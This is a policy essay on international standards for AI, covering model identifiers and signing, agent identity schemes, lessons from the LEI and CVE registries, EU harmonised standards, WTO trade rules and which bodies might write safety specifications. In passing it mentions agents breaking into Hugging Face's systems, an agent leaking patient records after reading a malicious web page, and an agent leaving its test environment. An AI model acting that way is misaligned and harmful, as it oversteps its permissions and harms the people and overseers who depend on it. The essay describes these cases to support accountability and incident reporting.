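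If one agent starts sending patients' records to a stranger, the hospital can use the agent's number to stop that agent and look for the cause. If the cause is a malicious web page, nobody has to withdraw Heron 2.

### Bills of materials, signatures and registers

A software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program, can already include AI models. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX did so in 2024. An entry can give a model's name, version, supplier, hash and training data, as well as the model it was derived from. Both formats are ready to use, but most AI-specific fields are optional, so two valid entries may contain very different amounts of information.

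Model signing shows who published a model's files. The publisher's software calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can use the publisher's public key to check that the files are complete and unchanged. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia began signing models in its catalogue that year. Signing remains voluntary, and a valid signature is not evidence that a model is safe, since a publisher can sign a harmful one.

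The EU AI Act takes a third approach. Providers must register most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in an EU database. Each entry must include the system's trade name and an unambiguous reference for tracing it, but the act does not require a hash of the weights. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators moved that year to postpone them to December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of those models.

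A bill of materials could hold the hash, the signature and the EU reference together, so these efforts need not compete. They lack a shared rule for when a changed model counts as a new one.

### Identifiers for agents

Chan and colleagues propose such a rule for the systems that companies run for their users. An identifier would have one part for the system and another for the "instance", roughly one conversation or one agent at work. A fine-tuned system would get a new system number linked to the original's. An agent that created other agents would give them a link to its own number.

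In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent carries out a telephone scam by creating several other agents, possibly at different AI companies, and each makes calls. The telephone company records every caller's identifier. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from those identifiers back to the first agent and its user. Investigators could sometimes get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers may mostly save time.

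An identifier is useful only if others can check it. An attacker might alter a genuine identifier on its way to the recipient, invent one, or attach one agent's identifier to another agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against invented identifiers. Protecting against misattached identifiers requires a secure link between the identifier and what the agent sends.

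*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds "identity binding", which ties an agent to a person or company as a number plate ties a car to its owner. The paper also discusses certificates stating, for instance, which tools an agent can use. Certificates can mislead, however. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often checked nothing, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

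The later paper also notes that agent identifiers help only if other parties recognise them, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes is useful to its first adopter. Signed domain names depend on recognition by others in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged in November 2025 that it was too early to assess whether agent identifiers would work at scale.

Internet engineers have started work on narrower tools. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF group took up in 2025, lets an operator sign its agent's requests so that a website can check where they came from. Another 2025 proposal, the Agent Name Service, would let agents look one another up by name, as browsers do with websites. Both were published as Internet-Drafts, which are not approved standards.

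The ITU has a broader programme. By June 2026 its security group, ITU-T Study Group 17, had 25 projects on AI agents, 17 of which it had started at a meeting that month (*LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI*, 2026). The projects include a common data model for agents' identities. The group approved none of the texts at that meeting, although one on general security requirements for AI entered the slower approval procedure. The group asked the IETF to map the IETF's own work against the list of projects and to consider a common set of identity layers for people and agents.

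On 9 July the union launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. The group is open to non-members and plans to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva in January 2027 (ITU, 2026). Such a group gathers experts before any formal standard exists (The Next Web, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, 2026). This one will produce definitions, designs and a plan for later standards.

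The focus group's terms of reference exclude AI governance, the protocols that agents use and the content of digital identity documents, which ITU treats as a national matter. Leaving that content to each country should make agreement easier, as leaving domestic postal law out of the postal union's treaty did. The number of projects is less encouraging. ITU reports that Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security group, has likened the task to developing Open Systems Interconnection. That project lost to a simpler rival that already worked.

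### A number for every company

Financial regulators faced a similar naming problem when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Lehman had thousands of subsidiaries, and banks and regulators recorded them under different names and numbers, so nobody could quickly work out who was owed what. The G20 governments backed a global legal entity identifier (LEI) in 2011 and endorsed a plan for it in 2012.

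The LEI has 20 characters. The first four show which organisation issued it, the next 14 identify the company, and the last two are check digits. The foundation that runs the system has the LEI 506700GE1G29325QX363. To check an LEI, a computer replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the result by 97. A valid LEI leaves a remainder of 1.

Each number has a public record that lists the company's legal name and address and, since 2017, its parent companies if it reports them. The foundation is a Swiss non-profit that accredits the issuers, and regulators from many countries oversee it. Companies pay an issuer to register and then to renew each year.

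Most companies did not get a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) for its convenience alone. American regulators began requiring LEIs in derivatives reports in 2012. The number of LEIs roughly doubled in the year before January 2018, when EU rules began barring investment firms from trading for corporate clients without one. More than two million entities now have an LEI, but many let their records lapse when no rule requires renewal, and LEIs are much less common outside finance.

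An AI record could use the LEI immediately to identify the company that developed a model or runs an agent. Applying the LEI's methods to the models themselves would be harder. Issuers can check a company against an official business register, but models have no equivalent, and a single model may have 800 versions. The annual fee would also deter volunteers who publish models for free.

### The vulnerability list and its single funder

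The existing registry closest in purpose is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which has numbered security flaws in software since 1999. CVE-2021-44228, for example, is a flaw in a widely used logging program. Software companies and other authorised organisations assign the numbers, and security tools around the world use them to match warnings with fixes. The non-profit MITRE runs the list under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

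The United States has always been the CVE program's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that the program's contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. At the last minute, CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months (Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*).

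The list never stopped, but the scare prompted rivals. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that a member of CVE's board had announced a foundation to take over the work, and that a Luxembourg security centre had launched a decentralised numbering system. The EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own identification scheme. If these systems diverge, one flaw could have three numbers, and a hospital's technicians would have to work out whether three warnings describe the same problem.

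The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated their contract and that the programme had apparently become a protected item in CISA's budget. But the terms are secret even from CVE's largely advisory board. Some Europeans remain uneasy about depending on one American contract and have discussed replacing CVE with a European identifier in EU law.

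CISA argues that private owners would have conflicts of interest and that the government should stay in charge. The Institute for Security and Technology instead proposes that several governments, charities and companies pay for a global catalogue of numbers, and that each country build its own services on top. A planned amendment to the 2027 US defence bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, June 2026). This would make American support more durable, but there would still be only one funder.

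CVE also shows how much work a list takes after everyone has adopted it. It had added more than 67,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-September, as AI tools sped up their discovery, and one forecast put the total for the year at 96,000 (O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). CISA published a plan that month to improve the records, but the plan set no targets or deadlines (Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

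Two of the programme's current problems would probably recur in a registry of AI models. Some organisations put several flaws under one number, which makes it hard to tell which flaws a repair has fixed. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a plan to change "should" to "must" in the rule of one flaw per number, and to penalise organisations that break it. The other problem is that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software, according to Tom Alrich, who leads a project on such identifiers (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026). An AI incident number would have the same weakness if the incident report did not identify the model in a form that software could match.

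### Privacy and agents that stay anonymous

Identifiers for weights and released versions raise few privacy problems because they name products, but an identifier for a personal agent can reveal a lot about its user. If an agent uses the same identifier with a pharmacy, a political party and a debt adviser, anyone who combines their records can learn things the user told none of them. Chan and colleagues compare this with the cookies that track people across websites. They also warn that governments could force companies to name the users behind particular agents, and that attackers could use leaked records to choose victims. These risks would particularly concern whistleblowers.

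A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only under set conditions, such as a court order. An agent could also show a different number to each website, and the intermediary could link the numbers. Both measures limit casual tracking, but they give the intermediary a valuable database that courts can open, so they offer little protection to users in countries without independent courts. The privacy objection is strong enough to justify keeping agent identifiers out of any first agreement on model identifiers, especially after the dispute over identity checks in New IP.

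Identifiers are also limited because people who want to hide will not register. A criminal can download a model, remove its signature and run it on a private computer. Others can borrow or steal a valid identifier. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July would have had no reason to show an identifier, because they broke in. A model identifier would have helped mainly afterwards, in matching the different accounts of the breach.

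Banks, telephone companies and other services can give agents some reason to carry an identifier by requiring one before allowing large payments or mass calls. This works only where they can distinguish agents from people and ordinary software, which is getting harder. If a bank can do so, and 95 of every 100 agents that contact it carry a valid identifier, its staff can look closely at the other five instead of all 100. Some of those five will belong to honest customers who value their privacy, which is one reason to follow Chan and colleagues and limit what agents without identifiers can do rather than exclude them.

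## How a voluntary specification becomes an obligation

If a bank refuses large payments from agents without identifiers, a voluntary numbering scheme becomes compulsory for anyone who wants an agent to make large payments through that bank. Governments, large buyers, insurers and trading partners can do the same with other specifications, making them expensive or illegal to ignore even though the text hasn't changed.

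### Contracts, insurance and certificates

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to put it in a contract. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) describes how the US Defense Department does this when it buys software. A project manager can name a standard in the call for bids, repeat it in the contract and check the supplier's work against it, leaving out any parts that don't suit the project. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers. Cihon adds that following a recognised standard can protect a firm in lawsuits and lower its insurance premiums.

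Purchasing rules don't always work, as the US government found with Open Systems Interconnection.

Buyers may also ask for a certificate. To get one for ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, companies must pass regular audits. The whole process can cost more than $100,000 per site, yet by 2017 companies in 171 countries held over 360,000 certificates, partly because a certificate improved their reputation with regulators. Cihon points out that the standard has not solved larger environmental problems.

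AI models are harder to certify. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts in 2025 about standards for fairness in language models. The experts reported that few companies had adopted international AI standards, although some had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Models change so often that a certificate may lose its value soon after an auditor issues it, so certifying the developer's organisation may make more sense.

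Customers also have less power over AI developers than over many other suppliers. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can require their suppliers to be certified. AI developers sell general-purpose models to hospitals, banks, schools and almost everyone else, so few customers are important enough to set terms.

### Trade rules and Peruvian sardines

Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires governments to base their compulsory product rules on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, if those standards exist or are nearly finished. A government is exempt if the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, for instance because of the country's climate or geography or a fundamental technological problem.

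Peru used this article against a 1989 European regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "sardines". Peruvian canneries used a related Pacific species. A 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations food standards body, allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for fish of that kind. Peru began its case in March 2001, according to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*, and the case reached the WTO's highest judges, the Appellate Body, the following year (*European Communities*, 2002).

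The Europeans argued that their consumers expected "sardines" to mean the European fish. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the judges found that nobody had established that most consumers in most member states had always made that association. The Codex standard was therefore neither ineffective nor inappropriate. In 2003 the Europeans changed their binding regulation because of this voluntary standard, allowing "sardines" on the Peruvian product together with the scientific name of the species.

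The judges also held that the Codex text did not need to have passed by consensus to count as an international standard. The WTO has no list of approved standards bodies, but a body counts as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In a later dispute between the United States and Mexico, the WTO Appellate Body found that a "dolphin-safe" standard for tuna failed this test because new countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation.

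By that reasoning, an AI testing standard from the ITU should qualify, since any state can join the ITU. Guidance from the Network probably would not, unless the Network opened its membership to all.

Article 2.4 has other limits. It does not oblige a government to regulate, and another government has to bring and prove a case to enforce it. Cihon counts about 25,000 notices of national measures and 473 complaints by 2015, but only six disputes. The agreement covers products and the processes used to make them, not basic research, and scholars disagree on whether it covers software sold without any physical product. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing.

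### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

The European Union gives standards a more direct legal effect. Since 1985 many of its product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. In a February 2026 letter, the European Commission explained the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations to write a standard.
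2. The organisation's experts draft it, and anyone can comment during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its original request.
4. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

Once a standard is cited, the authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and has to show that it has a proper quality management system. If it follows a cited standard, an inspector who objects has to find a reason why that was not enough. If it uses its own method, it has to prove that the method satisfies the law. The standard remains voluntary, but most companies will prefer to follow it.

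In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them.

### The AI Act waits for its standards

The AI Act relied on this system for high-risk AI, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Two of the standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee in June 2021. In May 2023, before legislators had finished the act, the Commission sent them its first request, with a deadline of April 2025.

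In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It had also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about risks to an organisation's objectives, while the act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of compliance with the act. If a trading partner complained under Article 2.4, the EU would presumably reply that the international standard was inappropriate for its aims.

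The Commission replaced its request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month companies were due to start complying. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

This was still too slow. The European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other compliance tools, but legislators chose fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules would have applied. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Its preamble lists late standards and late appointments of national authorities among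 the reasons for the delay.

Under the Commission's proposal, a company that disliked the rules could have postponed them by slowing down the drafting. Fixed dates make this harder, but legislators have now moved the date once, and companies may expect them to do so again.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, on quality management, on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication later that month. Publication alone has no legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission still has to review each published standard before deciding whether to cite it. The same programme also includes standards on other subjects, such as risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping.

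None of this work directly covers frontier models, and the 2026 regulation confirms that the code of practice for their developers does not create a presumption of conformity.

The EU made standards powerful by writing them into a law, but it then had to delay the law until they were ready. Governments that want AI incident reports or test results in a common form could avoid such a delay by finishing the specification before setting a compliance deadline.

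### Where market demand runs out

Cihon argued in 2019 that international standards could help countries and companies coordinate on AI. They could spread safer practices and make development more efficient. They could also build trust between rival laboratories, since a laboratory that publicly commits to a standard reveals something about its methods without revealing its research. Standards bodies already existed, and governments and companies already had ways to enforce standards.

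One large market could be enough to start the process. A multinational company that has to follow a standard in one country may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere, which gives it a reason to want the same rule for its competitors. After the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the manufacturer DuPont lobbied for a global ban.

Cihon distinguished "network" standards, which firms adopt because others use them, from "enforced" standards, which need outside pressure, much as Stein distinguished coordination from collaboration. Cihon also wrote that the further a practice is from an ordinary sale, the harder it is to get firms to adopt a standard for it. Market forces alone would not spread safety standards for basic research, because it has no customers to ask for them.

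The three candidate specifications differ in how far buyers' interests would carry them:

| Specification | What buyers and insurers would want | What probably needs a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact version they are paying for, and notice when it changes | Identifiers for models that a developer uses only internally |
| Evaluation protocol | Comparable scores for accuracy, reliability and security | Tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack third parties |
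| Incident report | Prompt notice of failures that affect them | Reports to the authorities about near misses and laboratory failures |

Identifiers have the best commercial prospects. A hospital that has tested one version of a model has reason to ask whether the supplier has replaced it, and can require the supplier by contract to disclose any replacement.

Customers have reason to demand some testing protocols but not others. A bank will pay for evidence that a model resists fraud, but it gains little from knowing whether the same model could help someone make a chemical weapon. An insurer might demand a chemical weapons test if courts could hold the developer liable for the damage, so a change in liability law could create demand that doesn't exist now.

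Incident reporting depends most on legislation. A customer may insist on being told about a breach of its own data, and an insurer may want detailed records before it pays a claim, but neither has much reason to share the information with a regulator or a rival developer. If a model misbehaves inside a laboratory before anyone has bought it, there may be no customer to notify.

### Companies that write their own rules

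Who writes a standard matters more when the standard has legal force. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that large technology companies dominated the European AI committee and that the public could not see whom its experts worked for.

Roberts and Ziosi heard similar concerns about international bodies. Some interviewees said that large companies placed experts on several countries' national committees, which matters because each country has one vote in ISO. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

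Company influence is a particular problem when a technical choice is also a moral or political one. An American rule of thumb treats a hiring process as possibly discriminatory if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. An AI system that selects 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants just passes. One interviewee said a system following this rule would be illegal in Britain. Engineers have the expertise to measure the two rates but not to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

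Some developers are not trying to shape these texts. Cihon noted in 2019 that leading AI laboratories were absent from standards committees, and six years later Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI and several others were still absent. AI products can work without a common standard, so these companies have less reason to attend than telephone or network companies do.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended industry's role, since companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also pointed to several safeguards:

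- CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have included small firms and civil society.
- An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and Europe's trade union confederation leads the group on inclusion.
- The EU pays four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work in all fields.
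- The European Parliament and member states can formally object to a standard after its citation.

The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. But a headcount can mislead because it doesn't measure how much each member works. If 40 company experts each work 20 hours a week on a standard and 60 other experts each work five, the companies have 40% of the seats but supply 73% of the hours (800 of 1,100).

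Outsiders cannot easily check the headcount either. The committee's internal website shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission says it has no official figures. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, noted that the committee's minutes and membership were still not public. In November the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

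Publishing the names of experts' employers and clients would be an easy improvement. Wider participation is also desirable, but it can slow agreement. Roberts and Ziosi found that newcomers sometimes reopened questions on which a group had nearly agreed. ISO standards already take 18 to 36 months to develop.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the traditional bodies concentrate on well-established management practices, and that AI institutes and industry groups write the faster-changing technical details. This would save time, but it would not reduce companies' influence, because the industry groups work even more closely with AI developers.

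The best protection for the three AI specifications may be to leave political decisions, such as which incidents companies must report, to legislators. Some choices will still be both technical and political, such as how much a company can alter a model before it needs a new identifier. A developer might want a rule that lets an old test result cover as many later versions as possible.

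## Who would write and maintain AI safety specifications

At least five bodies could write the three AI specifications. Two are long established and open to every country, one links government testing institutes, and AI companies back the other two. The choice of body affects what a specification contains as well as how soon it appears. For example, states, government laboratories and AI developers would probably disagree about how much a developer can change a model before old test results stop applying.

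### The five candidates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which wrote the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The subcommittee's members are national standards bodies, some government agencies and others independent, as Kerry explained in *Small yards, big tents* (2024). A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft, but neither the United States nor China can do so alone.

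The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) also includes both countries, but China does not belong to the Network. The Network issues guidance, not formal standards, and each government pays for its own institute.

The Appia Foundation is a newer body hosted by the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software projects, usually with fees from member companies. OpenAI helped found Appia and describes its purpose in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Appia will write open, modular specifications that turn general standards into criteria an assessor can check. For example, a general standard might require developers to control access to their models, and an Appia specification could list the records an assessor should inspect. An assessor in another country could then reuse the evidence instead of repeating the work.

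Finally, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents.

| | SC 42 | ITU | The Network | Appia Foundation | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National standards bodies, one vote each | Member states; companies help draft | Government institutes, by consensus | Probably member companies, as in other Linux Foundation projects | Three companies so far |
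| United States and China | Both | Both | United States only | American host; OpenAI is a founder | American companies only |
| Skill in frontier AI | Moderate; strongest on management | Low; strongest on networks and identity | High | Potentially high | Very high |
| Speed | 18 to 36 months | About a month to most of a year, once a draft is ready | 20 months from founding to first guidance | No record yet | No record yet |
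| Openness | Experts join through national bodies | States and paying members; focus groups admit others | Members write; companies and civil society attend some meetings | Promises open specifications | No published rules yet |
| Funding | Members' fees, sales of standards and experts' employers | States' contributions and companies' fees | Each member's government | Probably member companies | Probably the companies |
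| Free to read | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Probably | No texts yet |

China takes part in SC 42 and the ITU, which have little experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Network and the three companies have that experience but do not include China. SC 42 may be gaining it. Roberts and Ziosi heard in 2025 that OpenAI was absent from standards committees, but OpenAI now reports taking part in SC 42 and contributing to work at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

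The price of ISO standards is a smaller problem, but it matters for a form that thousands of hospitals and banks might have to fill in. One solution is to publish the text jointly with the ITU, whose edition anyone could download for free. The ITU already shares some standards this way with JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, including the one for JPEG images. The organisations also began a series of joint AI standards summits in New Delhi in October 2024, according to ITU's *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*.

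### China's standards work

China's government has taken these standards bodies more seriously than most Western governments have. Kerry describes a system in which ministries lead and companies do most of the technical work, under a 2021 national strategy that made AI a priority. In the United States, industry leads, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology brings people together and is one participant among many.

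In November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects, such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns. The administration called this the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI.

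The total is the Chinese government's own count, and nearly two-thirds of it has little to do with frontier safety. Other members still have to approve the result of a project, so leading it doesn't give a country control. But the leader usually supplies the first draft, and everyone else has to argue against existing wording.

Chinese institutions are also prominent in the ITU's AI work, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026). The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads an effort to turn the ITU's benchmark standard, F.748.44, into a shared testing system. Huawei and China Mobile support the focus group on agents' identities, along with the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security group, complained that Western executives no longer know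 what the ITU is, whereas his Chinese colleagues "have planned it, they have organized themselves".

Some American analysts see this as a threat. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's diplomats as on the offensive over AI governance. If American officials take the same view, they may resist a harmless text because a Chinese institute drafted it, much as the New IP proposals drew suspicion for more than their technical content.

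ITU officials are more optimistic about standards than about treaties. At the union's July 2026 summit in Geneva, deputy secretary-general Tomas Lamanauskas told a panel that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reported. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the union's standardisation bureau, argued that international standards were the most practical place to start cooperating on AI governance.

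Both men work for an organisation that produces standards, so their preference is unsurprising. Political strain also affects standards bodies. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, described a more fragmented world in which it is "much more difficult to reach consensus".

### OpenAI's case for American leadership

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, dated 21 September 2026, proposes a mechanism to help national and international standards for frontier AI complement each other. It also proposes common measurements and incident-reporting protocols.

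*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the first proposal, standards would be set through CAISI and national industry bodies, building on safety institutes in ten other countries. These countries include Germany and India, although UK AISI does not list either as a separate member of the Network. They do not include China. Each government would decide whether to write the standards into its own law, and the standards would not be licences or conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI compares this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority.

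The second proposal would give countries common severity levels for incidents. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that an OpenAI official said the company wants international standards for incidents both in tests before release and in the real world. OpenAI also wants to measure recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems doing more of the work of developing their successors. Companies could use shared measures to report how much of their research runs without people, and the standards could specify which automated processes need immediate human review.

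OpenAI wants the United States to lead this effort through existing institutions. Its account of Appia argued that national institutions such as CAISI can develop the necessary expertise, then work as a network to agree on methods and recognise trusted evidence. CAISI has already tested OpenAI's models, and the companies behind the planned Standards Authority are all American.

But CAISI is currently a weak foundation. *Check Before Launch*, a policy paper from the American think tank Third Way, puts the centre's budget at $15 million and calls this too little for reliable safety testing. IFP, another think tank, has proposed $84 million a year, more than five times as much. The funding would also have to last, since someone has to correct and update a specification for as long as people use it. The vulnerability list's funding scare in 2025 showed the risk of depending on one government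 contract.

China may also refuse to follow. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. The American National Standards Institute runs SC 42's secretariat and China still takes part, so American leadership need not put China off entirely, but in SC 42 China has its own vote and can lead projects. OpenAI's plan would put a US government agency at the centre, and CAISI has said that it will advocate for American interests. OpenAI says the standards should not favour any country, but Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on that. China might borrow useful parts of the text while promoting its own version through the ITU.

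### Britain's route through best practice

The British institute has chosen a less formal approach, described on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It plans to work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. It believes that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, during a model's development.

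Let's Encrypt used a draft of ACME, the protocol for issuing website certificates, for more than three years before the standard appeared. If several AI laboratories try a practice before a committee votes on it, the committee can know what resources the practice requires and where it fails.

But developers can withdraw from this arrangement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but note that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may hesitate to recommend practices they dislike.

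### The companies' own authority

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and their working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

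The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA is powerful because the law supports it. Most firms that trade with the public have to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

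The three AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, Stan reports. They now intend to go ahead without it. OpenAI had promised to build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support".

Without legal backing, the authority would look more like a trade association than FINRA. The companies have not explained how it would enforce its rules, and a developer it expelled could keep selling its models. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised the idea. The same month, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

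Self-regulation could also harm smaller competitors. Suppose the authority requires a certified audit that costs $2 million for each new model. One audit would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $20 million. The large company could sincerely regard the audit as a modest safety measure and still benefit if the small one leaves the market.

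The plan's supporters can fairly reply that the three companies know more about frontier models than any international committee and could finish a text much sooner. Weak enforcement also matters little for a common report form, which companies have no strong reason to abandon, but it matters far more for a safety test that could delay a profitable release.

### A venue for each specification

The Network should probably write the first draft of the incident report specification, and SC 42 should approve and maintain it. The Network's institutes work with frontier developers and know which details a safety researcher needs, such as how an agent left its test environment. SC 42 would give China and many other countries outside the Network a vote but not a veto. Experts could update the list of incident types between editions. An SC 42 standard would also have a better claim than the Network's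 guidance to count as an international standard under trade law.

The strongest argument against this arrangement is that SC 42 would be slow. If it started in early 2027 and took its usual 18 to 36 months, it would finish between mid-2028 and early 2030. The Standards Authority could have a form in use long before then, and its members hold much of the evidence about frontier incidents. If the Authority produces a form, SC 42 should start from it instead of writing its own. Outsiders would still need to check the form for missing fields, since developers might prefer not to record how long they took to notice a failure.

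The Network should lead on evaluation protocols, and the ITU should publish the parts that involve no secrets, such as how to count attempts and report uncertainty. The Network's joint tests are the closest thing in AI to the key comparisons of measurement laboratories. Some of its members can also discuss hazardous test questions in confidence, which an open committee cannot do. The Network currently relies on Britain for coordination. To maintain its protocols, it would need a small permanent staff like the postal union's bureau.

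The case for putting the ITU in charge instead is that China is already building a testing system there. If Chinese laboratories use that system and the Network's members use another, nobody will be able to compare their scores. Stokel-Walker also notes that whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as safe, and a group without China would be deciding that for Chinese developers too.

This is a serious objection, but F.748.44 has no main heading for misuse or dangerous capabilities, and governments are unlikely to share their weapons tests with the ITU's whole membership. A Chinese institute and a member of the Network could instead run the same published protocol on one downloadable model and exchange their results for each task, without either having to join the other's organisation.

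The Linux Foundation is the best fit to write the specification for model identifiers, which ISO and IEC would then approve, as they did in 2021 when they adopted an earlier version of the foundation's SPDX format as an international standard. The foundation already hosts SPDX, which describes software components, and the project behind the free model-signing tool. Appia could add criteria for checking that a model's record is accurate. Maintenance should be fairly cheap because no organization is needed to issue a cryptographic hash.

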